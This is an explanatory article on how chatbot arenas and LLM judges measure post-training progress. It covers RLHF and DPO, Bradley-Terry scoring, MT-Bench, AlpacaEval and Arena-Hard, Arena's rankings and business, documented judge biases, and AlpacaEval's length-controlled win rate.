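# Human-preference arenas and model judges as measures of progress in post-training

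## What arenas and model judges are, and why post-training research uses them

A human-preference arena is a website where people send a request to two unnamed language models, read both answers and vote for the better one. A model judge is a language model that replaces the human voter. It either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Developers of chat assistants use both to decide whether a change in training has improved a model, and they report the scores when they release one. The largest arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since 28 January 2026 (Arena, 2026).

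Arenas and model judges both measure which answer a reader likes. Whether that is also the better answer is an empirical question, and it matters a lot because research on chat models consists largely of trying many small changes and keeping the ones that score higher. A person running these experiments can read some of the answers and overrule the score, but an AI system running them unattended would have little besides the score to judge by.

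### How post-training works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question about the capital of Peru with more quiz questions instead of an answer. Post-training then trains the model to be an assistant, using example answers, preference data or reinforcement learning. Developers usually apply several methods, one after another.

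Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer continues next-token training on those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. A model picks up format and tone quickly. It learns much less about what makes one answer worse than another, because it sees only good answers and because an unexpected synonym can add as much to the training loss as a wrong date.

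Reinforcement learning from human feedback supplies the missing comparison. Labellers see several answers to one prompt (between four and nine for InstructGPT) and rank them. From the rankings the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), such that

P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm also penalises the model more the further it drifts from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. In the best-known result of the InstructGPT work, labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

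Direct preference optimization pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and the derivation is short. Let π₀ be the starting model and β the weight of the drift penalty. The model π that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that term cancels. The developer can therefore put the expression straight into the preference formula above and train the chat model on pairs, minimizing

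−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] ),

where y₁ is the answer the labeller preferred. The whole procedure runs much like ordinary fine-tuning. Academic groups and developers of open models took it up quickly, and the number of post-trained variants that somebody had to compare grew accordingly.

### Why the results are hard to score

Developers can measure progress in pretraining by the model's loss on held-out text, which is the average negative log probability it assigns to each next token. This measurement needs no human reader and gives the same result on every run. Maths problems with numerical answers are nearly as convenient, since a short program can compare the model's answer with the key. Developers now also use such checks as a reward in training.

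Most of what people ask of an assistant has no single correct answer. A request for a letter to a landlord has thousands of good answers with hardly a sentence in common, so comparing them with one reference letter would give most of them low scores. Loss on held-out examples is also a poor guide. Ouyang and colleagues found that, by this measure, their fine-tuned models began to overfit after one pass through the example answers, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings.

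Researchers often ask readers to choose between two answers rather than mark each out of ten, because one person's seven is another's five and a choice needs no shared scale. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats its opponent's, with a tie commonly counting as half. Rafailov and colleagues tested their method this way. They had GPT-4 compare the method's summaries and dialogue replies with reference answers, reported the win rates, and ran a smaller study with human readers to check GPT-4's judgments. Much of the post-training literature since has followed that pattern.

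A win rate is always relative to an opponent, though. If one laboratory reports 60% against one model and another reports 55% against a different model, the two figures can't be compared without some way of linking the opponents. Arena's scoring addresses this problem.

### From a vote to an Arena score

On Arena, a user types a prompt of any kind, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The user picks the better answer, declares a tie or calls both bad, and only then sees the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear do not count, according to Contrary Research's profile of the company. Nobody tells voters what "better" means, so they may favor accuracy, brevity or a pleasant tone.

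Some votes now come from direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model. In March 2026 the site began to turn 10% of these chats into battles between two models drawn at random. The resulting votes have counted since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). They are cast mid-conversation, and the requests tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. The extra votes narrow the error bars, but they also changed the mix of requests behind the ranking, which alone can move a model's score.

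With many competitors, most pairs meet rarely or never. Arena (2026) listed 427 models in its text ranking on 22 November 2026, which makes 90,951 possible pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model much older than chatbots, gets round this by giving each competitor i a single strength sᵢ and deriving every chance of winning from a difference in strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

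Fitting it means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In practice this is a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. The reward-model formula above has the same form, with answers in place of models, so a laboratory that trains on preference data and then enters Arena relies on the same statistical assumption in both training and evaluation.

Only differences between strengths matter, which leaves the zero point and the unit free. Arena multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adds a constant, so that the gaps read like those between chess ratings. For two Arena scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ the formula becomes

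P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400)).

An arena score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores, because the gap between two scores determines the expected win rate. With a 10-point gap, the higher-scored model's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−10/400)), or about 51.4%. This rises to about 57% at 50 points, 64% at 100 points, and 91% at 400 points.

Bradley-Terry gives each model a single strength, which is a strong assumption. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C equally often, the odds multiply, so A should beat C at four to one, or 80% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. A model that writes good code and dull prose may beat some rivals on one kind of request and lose to them on another, and its score then depends on how many requests of each kind users sent. Bradley-Terry also treats strength as constant over time. The Elo system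 of chess, which Arena used at first, instead updates ratings game by game, so recent results weigh more. News reports still call the figure an Elo score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the web-development ranking in *Text Arena (Coding)* and correctly gives Bradley-Terry as the method.

Logistic regression does have room for other influences on a vote, and Arena has used it. In the battles that grew out of direct chats, its staff found that voters favoured Model A, the one on the left, and also favoured models from the developer whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. They added a term for each effect. In outline:

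log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + (position effect) + (same-developer effect).

The fit estimates the two effects together with the models' strengths, so the published gap between two models describes a battle without either effect. This corrects only for the biases included in the fit, and any others remain in the estimated strengths.

### Three automatic stand-ins

An arena suits a finished model better than one in development. Votes take days or weeks to accumulate, and a post-training team may want to compare dozens of variants in a week. Researchers therefore built benchmarks that use a fixed list of prompts instead of users' requests and a model judge instead of voters, and three of these benchmarks became standard.

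| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 two-turn questions | none in the usual mode | GPT-4 | average mark from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (2024) | 805 single-turn instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 (2024) | 500 prompts from Arena users | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |

MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), comes from the same Berkeley-led group as Arena. It has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, coding and maths. Every question has a follow-up that depends on the first answer. For example, one question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks for a rewrite in which each sentence begins with the letter A. The judge marks each turn, using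 a reference answer for maths and reasoning. The paper also supported the use of model judges by showing that GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with each other. With only 80 questions and a ten-point scale, MT-Bench soon gave strong models similar scores near the top.

AlpacaEval, from a group at Stanford, uses pairwise comparisons instead of marking each answer separately. A judge model compares each answer with a stored answer from one fixed baseline model. The 805 instructions come from several earlier collections, and most are short everyday requests. The first version, released in 2023, used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline. Newer models soon beat it almost every time, so the developers replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo in the second version. That version also uses the probability the judge assigns to each verdict instead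 of the verdict alone, so a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one.

Arena-Hard draws its prompts from Arena. Li, Chiang, Frick and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, grouped about 200,000 user requests by topic and had a language model check each one against seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. They then sampled 500 prompts from the topics that scored high. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates the two models' answers on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". It repeats the comparison with the answers in swapped order, because judges tend to favour one position. The second edition, from 2025, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. It compares models with OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

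A developer can run any of the three in an afternoon, on a model that nobody outside the laboratory has seen. But a fixed opponent becomes less useful as models improve. Once a model wins nine comparisons in ten, its score has little room to rise, and the maintainers have to pick a stronger opponent and start a new series of scores. Arena, by contrast, keeps receiving new models and new requests. However, it no longer relies only on human voters. In October 2026 the company began using a model judge to detect failed commands in its ranking of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools over many steps.

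### Arena's text ranking in late 2026

Arena presents the text ranking as an answer to the question of which model is best at everyday chat. On 22 November 2026 it rested on 9,241,799 votes. A weekly table from a Chinese technology news site, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), adds error bars and vote counts for the week of 23 to 29 November, with the same ten scores that Arena itself showed:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
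|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
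| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Google makes the Gemini models, Meta makes Muse, and Anthropic makes Claude.

The gap between first and tenth place is 26 points, which by the formula gives the leader a 53.7% chance of beating the tenth model. Two weeks earlier, IT之家 (2026) reported a gap of 29 points, or a 54.2% chance. The leader's error bar overlaps those of the next three models, so it is unclear from the votes which of these four models people like best. Scores also shift while a model has few votes. In the separate web-development ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1838 ±21 in mid-November, after 1,215 votes, and 1822 ±15 two weeks later, after 2,159.

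Even models that score far below the leader should win many votes against it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Arena recommends as a solid model at a hundredth of the price, scores 1436, and the leader should beat it only 63% of the time. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, scores 1305, and the leader should beat it 78% of the time. Voters should therefore still choose the small model's answer on more than one in five everyday requests. One plausible reason is that both models answer many of these requests well, so taste or chance decides the vote.

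The order also doesn't follow the developers' version numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026 with an emphasis on coding agents and multi-step reasoning. It ranks thirtieth, at 1482, some 20 points below the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Its post-training may have made its chat answers less appealing, or Anthropic may have been aiming at work that everyday chat doesn't exercise. The score is compatible with either explanation. In web development, where voters compare working pages, the top ten spread over 77 points, and the leader should beat the tenth model 61% of the time. Win probabilities, unlike absolute scores, are comparable between the two rankings, and they suggest that voters see clearer differences when the task is to build something.

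### From university project to company

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In March 2024 it started evaluating models for developers, including unreleased ones listed on the site under codenames, according to a June 2025 post by LMArena. By June 2025 it had become a business. Its founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica, had raised $100 million that May at a reported valuation of $600 million, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led the round.

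In September 2025, LMArena's *New Product* announced AI Evaluations, a paid service that analyses the community's votes to help model laboratories and other businesses find weaknesses in their models and improve them. In a press release of 6 January 2026, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organizations it works with, and reported an annualized run rate above $30 million and a new investment of $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By late June, the company reported a run rate of $100 million and a total of more than 82 million votes. In October, it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

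Arena sells evaluations to laboratories whose models it ranks in public. When it became a company, it promised that the leaderboard would favour no provider (quoted in Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*), and its business depends on people believing the ranking. Yet the same votes serve as a public measure of a model and as paid guidance on how to raise that measure, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the rules for submitting models treat all developers alike. In September 2025 Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data, launched a rival ranking named SEAL Showdown, with voters from more than 100 countries and separate results by region, profession and age group (Bloomberg Government, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Scale promotes it as addressing a real weakness of open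 arenas, which is that voters are self-selected and many are technology enthusiasts.

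## Running a model judge and testing it for bias

Most of the procedure for running a model judge comes from the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 as judges and found weaknesses, several of which later studies have also found in newer models.

### Setting up the comparison

A post-training team starts with a set of prompts and an opponent. Comparing every variant with every other takes 190 pairings for 20 variants, and the number grows roughly with the square of the number of variants. Comparing each variant with one stored baseline answer per prompt takes only 20 pairings, but the choice of baseline affects the scores. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared six versions of the open model Tülu 2 with AlpacaEval's stored GPT-4 answers, which average 363 words,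 and then with GPT-4 answers about as long as Tülu's own. All six versions won more often in the second comparison. The win rate of the largest version without preference training rose from 7.3% to 10.9%.

MT-Bench's default judging instruction tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then name a winner or a tie. It also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, but such warnings seem to do little. With the full instruction, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs. When Zheng and colleagues used a shorter instruction without the warning about order or the request for an explanation, the figure was 62.5%, a difference of two questions out of 80.

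Giving the judge a criterion suited to the task helps more. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and counted a success when the one correct answer scored highest. Adding a one-sentence criterion, such as a request to check that the mathematical reasoning is valid, raised the success rate from 71.7% to 74.7%. The rate rose by 12 points in maths and 3.3 points in safety, with no clear change in the other categories. Both researchers work for a vendor, Composo AI, but they fixed the criteria before collecting any data.

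For questions with a correct answer, the judge also needs a solution to compare against. In one of the MT-Bench study's examples, two assistants add up a bookshop bill and get $115 and $295. GPT-4, as the judge, accepted $295, although it got the correct total of $280 when asked the question alone. In 20 trials with maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times under the default instruction, 6 times when it had to solve the problem before judging, and 3 times when the prompt included a solution it had written separately.

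The team must also choose between pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring. Scoring each answer alone needs fewer calls when there are many models, and it avoids any effect from the order in which the judge sees the answers. But a ten-point scale is coarse. In Lail and Markham's test, 20.4% of results were ties, and averaging eight marks per answer reduced this to 4.5%. Marks may also shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison is therefore better for two variants that differ only slightly, provided the team controls for answer order.

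### Order of presentation

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks about business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, each reply with a list of seven points. GPT-4, acting as the judge, prefers whichever answer comes first and calls it more detailed. Its reason is the coverage of dress code and language when GPT-3.5's answer is first, and the mention of titles and eye contact when Vicuna's is first. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a person who read only one would notice nothing wrong.

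With a single call, GPT-3.5 would get 1 or 0 for this question, depending on the order. The MT-Bench study instead makes two calls and awards a win only if the same answer wins both times. Everything else is a tie, so each model gets half a point here. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges for image editing, describes a more lenient rule that accepts a winner when the other order gives a tie. A third option is to average the two results. From GPT-3.5's side, the scores are:

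| GPT-3.5's answer first | Vicuna's answer first | Strict rule | Lenient rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wins | GPT-3.5 wins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 wins | tie | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 wins | Vicuna wins (the etiquette case) | 0.5 | unresolved | 0.5 |
| Vicuna wins | Vicuna wins | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How a team counts ties can change the reported win rate. Suppose a variant wins 40 of 100 comparisons in both orders, loses 30 in both orders, and ties the other 30 because the verdict flips when the order changes. Its win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win and 57% if the team drops ties.

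To see how often verdicts flip when the order of the answers is swapped, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice and asked the judges to compare the two answers. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. These pairs were hard to judge because the answers were so alike. When the answers came from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs. Consistency also varied by subject, at 86% in maths and coding but 42% in writing. Two variants from neighbouring training runs are likely to give similar answers, so a post-training team should expect many flips.

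Newer judges can be just as strongly biased by position, and they sometimes favour the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts how many of three judges' verdicts on pairs of summaries depended on the order in which the summaries were shown. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent verdicts. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these cases, and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second in 273 of its 329 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 cases and a weaker preference, choosing the second in 68 and the first in 38.

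Some flips are noise, because a judge can change its verdict when it sees the same prompt again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two judges ten times on 80 Arena-Hard prompts without changing the order. One judge changed its verdict about 3% of the time and the other 6% to 8%. A team can measure this rerun rate for its own judge and subtract it from the flip rate. The image-editing judge Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap but only 10.5% after an identical rerun, so most of its flips came from order.

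Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 and called order bias negligible, but each test pair was two copies of the same answer. The 2023 judges also returned ties on identical answers, and still failed when the answers differed slightly. Soumik's other results suggest that order still matters. Under the strict rule, Claude Sonnet 4 ended with ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs. Asking it to reason step by step and give marks on five criteria cut this to 12.5%, because its verdicts contradicted each other less often.

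The strict rule also discards some correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer in each pair has superficial appeal, the rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because a tie counts as an error. An alternative that needs only one call per prompt is to choose the order at random. The bias then averages out over many prompts, although individual verdicts remain unreliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to avoid the second call by predicting a flip from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict.

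### Agreement with human labels

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so the team needs human verdicts on some of the same pairs. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 and a labeller agreed 85% of the time when both chose a winner, compared with 81% for two labellers. These figures exclude ties and flips, which left only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a labeller. With ties and flips included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and labellers and 63% between labellers, where random guessing would give 33%.

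The result also doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged better than people. Suppose three labellers vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three labellers. A judge that follows the majority can therefore agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues point this out and give a better ceiling, how often a labeller agrees with the majority. That was 90%, and GPT-4 fell somewhat short of it.

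Agreement also depended on how close the two models were in strength, ranging from about 70% when they were close to near 100% when one was much stronger. The lower figure is the one that applies to a typical post-training change. A team that validates its judge on a mix of strong and weak models will overestimate how well the judge separates its own variants.

A judge can agree closely with human labels and still have a particular bias. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges favoured longer answers and the fourth, Skywork, did not. The paper warns that overall accuracy against human labels can obscure such differences. Testing for a bias directly means changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same.

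### Length and content

Zheng and colleagues tested model judges for length bias by padding 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Padding shows that some judges reward length alone. In ordinary use, though, longer answers usually contain more, and a reader may have good reason to prefer them. Hu and colleagues therefore split the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

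quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but by definition not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. The researchers estimate it by the answer's conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

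They tested desirability and information mass on AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 as the model, the baseline and the judge. To vary desirability, they asked for biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic answers while keeping the entropy about the same. The win rate fell well below 50%. Pasting the same answer three times also lowered it, so extra words without new information did not help. To vary information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons with the normal ones, and detailed answers won 65.8%.

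Longer answers won more often only up to a point. When Hu and colleagues set a target length, answers averaging 146 words won 20.7% of comparisons and those averaging 708 words won 71.2%, but at 913 words the win rate fell to 67.0%. They suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which lowers their desirability.

Twenty-five human raters had preferences similar to GPT-4's. Detailed answers won 61.6% of their comparisons and concise answers only 10.8%. Detailed answers won 65.8% with GPT-4 as judge, which is 15.8 points above an even result, compared with 11.6 points for the human raters. Most of the judge's apparent length bias in this experiment was therefore a preference that the raters shared. That doesn't prove that the extra content was useful, since people may also mistake detail for quality, and all the raters worked in technology. The formula is also an assumption, and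 entropy can't distinguish a useful fact from an irrelevant one. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to treat every point gained through length as an error. A correction that removes the whole effect of length, such as the regression in the next section, may also remove credit for content that people want.

Matching answer lengths before judging can limit the effect. Hu and colleagues generated baseline answers in five length bands and compared each model with the band nearest its own length. They applied this to Tülu 2 models trained with direct preference optimization, which made the largest model's answers about 45% longer. The training raised that model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, but by 7.0 points against length-matched baselines. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Preference training still improved the answers by the length-matched measure,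 but the ordinary win rate overstated the improvement.

Length bias also differs between judges. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A second test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type.

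| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that didn't favour padded answers could detect missing content.

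### Formatting and confident tone

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the large gap between them and those four judges is unlikely to be chance. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. A team can also convert both answers to plain text before judging, though this also removes any real benefit of the formatting.

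Tone is harder to remove because it is part of the wording. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built SciStyleBench to test whether judges of research ideas respond to content or style. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and made 15 variants of each with DeepSeek-V3. Some variants change only the style, for example by adding a grand vision, claims of novelty or greater certainty. Others remove the support for an idea, insert a logical flaw or add substance. Human annotators checked a sample of the style-only rewrites and found that about 93% kept the scientific content.

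The four general-purpose judges in the study were Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, their scores for a restyled idea differed by 0.57 points from their scores for a neutral paraphrase. Clarity scores shifted most, by 1.19 points. The measure counts shifts in either direction, so random variation in a judge's scores adds to it. More worryingly, the judges gave a higher score to the idea with better content in only 50% of pairs. When a strong idea in plain language was paired with a weak one in persuasive language, they scored the strong idea higher 55% of the time. Ties count as failures in both tests, so rates near 50% don't necessarily mean the judges were guessing.

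Such averages also combine very different judges. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B recognised the better content in 86% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 2%. In one setting, OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review papers, never recognised the better content, and style barely affected its scores, apparently because it gave almost everything the same score. A test for style bias therefore needs to include some pairs that differ in substance, because otherwise a judge that can't tell answers apart will look unbiased.

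Telling the judges to consider the influence of style hardly helped. The average shift went from 0.57 to 0.58, and the strong idea's win rate from 55% to 57%. Ji and colleagues had more success with a small model trained to identify the style and pass a note about it to the judge. The shift fell to 0.50, and strong ideas won 90% of the time. But the small model learned the benchmark's style categories, so it may do worse on others. The researchers also pooled overconfidence with the other styles and tested no judge from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it remains uncertain how a confident tone affects the judges that large laboratories use.

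### Preference for the judge's own answers

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the higher win rates reflected self-preference. A strong model may write better answers and rate them accordingly, so a high win rate for its own work is not enough to show bias.

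Comparing different judges on the same answer avoids this problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, several models rank a set of answers that includes their own. Bias is the average rank the other models give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other models place an answer third on average and its own model places it first, the bias is +2. The answer's quality cancels out, but the figure may still overstate any one model's bias, because other models that rank their own answers too high push the rest down.

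Tests for self-preference need a further control on difficult questions, because a judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer by mistake. It would be just as likely to pick a similar wrong answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore replaces the judge's wrong answer with one from a model of similar ability, and counts only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

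Laboratories face a related risk when the judge comes from the same family as the model under test. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines this risk with judges that never score their own outputs, and cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them. A team that fine-tunes a model on GPT-5.4's answers and then uses GPT-5.4 as the judge could run into the same bias, since the training makes the two models more alike.

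The simplest precaution is to use a judge from an unrelated family. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes a panel of different models, which can dilute each member's preference for its own family but can't remove a bias that most members share. Four of the five judges in Soumik's test strongly favoured markdown, so a panel of all five would favour it too.

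## Correcting a judge's win rates for length

Matching the lengths of two answers before judging them, as Hu and colleagues did, requires new baseline answers for every length band. It takes less work to keep the existing comparisons and remove the effect of length statistically, as AlpacaEval has done since 2024. Its length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, and many papers on post-training methods have reported it as their main result.

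AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because people seemed to share the judge's preference for longer answers. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, crowd workers chose the longer answer 64% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of workers on 62.2% of pairs, compared with 65.7% for a single worker. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, the developers saw that a model could gain a lot by writing more. They also came to suspect that the workers' preference came from how the labels had been collected.

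### The regression

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, predict the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression, the same kind of model that produces Arena scores. For a tested model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, it reads

P(judge prefers m's answer) = σ( [θ_m − θ_b] + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + [ψ_m − ψ_b] · γ_x ).

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general difference in strength between the two models, as in Bradley-Terry.

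The second term is the effect of length. ΔL is the length of m's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of this difference over all prompts, so ΔL/s has the same scale for every model. The term uses tanh, which rises steeply around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1, because a tenth extra paragraph should sway the verdict less than the first. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length, and each tested model has its own.

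The third term accounts for differences between prompts. For example, if the baseline is much better at coding than at anything else, most models will lose to it on coding prompts whatever the length of their answers. γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x in this sense, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much model m's results depend on it. Difficulty isn't a property of the tested model, but including it explains some of the variation in the verdicts and makes the other estimates more precise.

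The developers estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all models on the leaderboard together, and then keep them fixed. They fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, from its 805 verdicts. Adding a new model therefore leaves all earlier scores unchanged.

To get the corrected win rate, they set ΔL to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, and the average over the prompts is

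length-controlled win rate = 100 × mean of σ( [θ_m − θ_b] + [ψ_m − ψ_b] · γ_x ).

Suppose m and the baseline are equally good, so that the first and third terms are zero, and φ is 0.6. If m's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the scaled length difference is tanh(1), or 0.76. The raw win rate is then σ(0.6 × 0.76) = σ(0.456), or about 61%, and the corrected win rate is σ(0), or 50%. If m's answers were two standard deviations longer, the raw win rate would be only 64%, and it would stay below 65% however long they were. If m were also slightly better, with a strength difference of 0.3, the raw win rate at one standard deviation would be 68% and the corrected one 57%.

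The corrected score keeps two properties of a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if m scores 57% against b, then b scores 43% against m. Dividing a win rate by answer length would lose both properties.

### Asking models to write more or less

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to answer in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information. The baseline is always GPT-4 Turbo's default answers, and each cell shows the raw win rate followed by the corrected one.

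| Model | Told to be concise | Default | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
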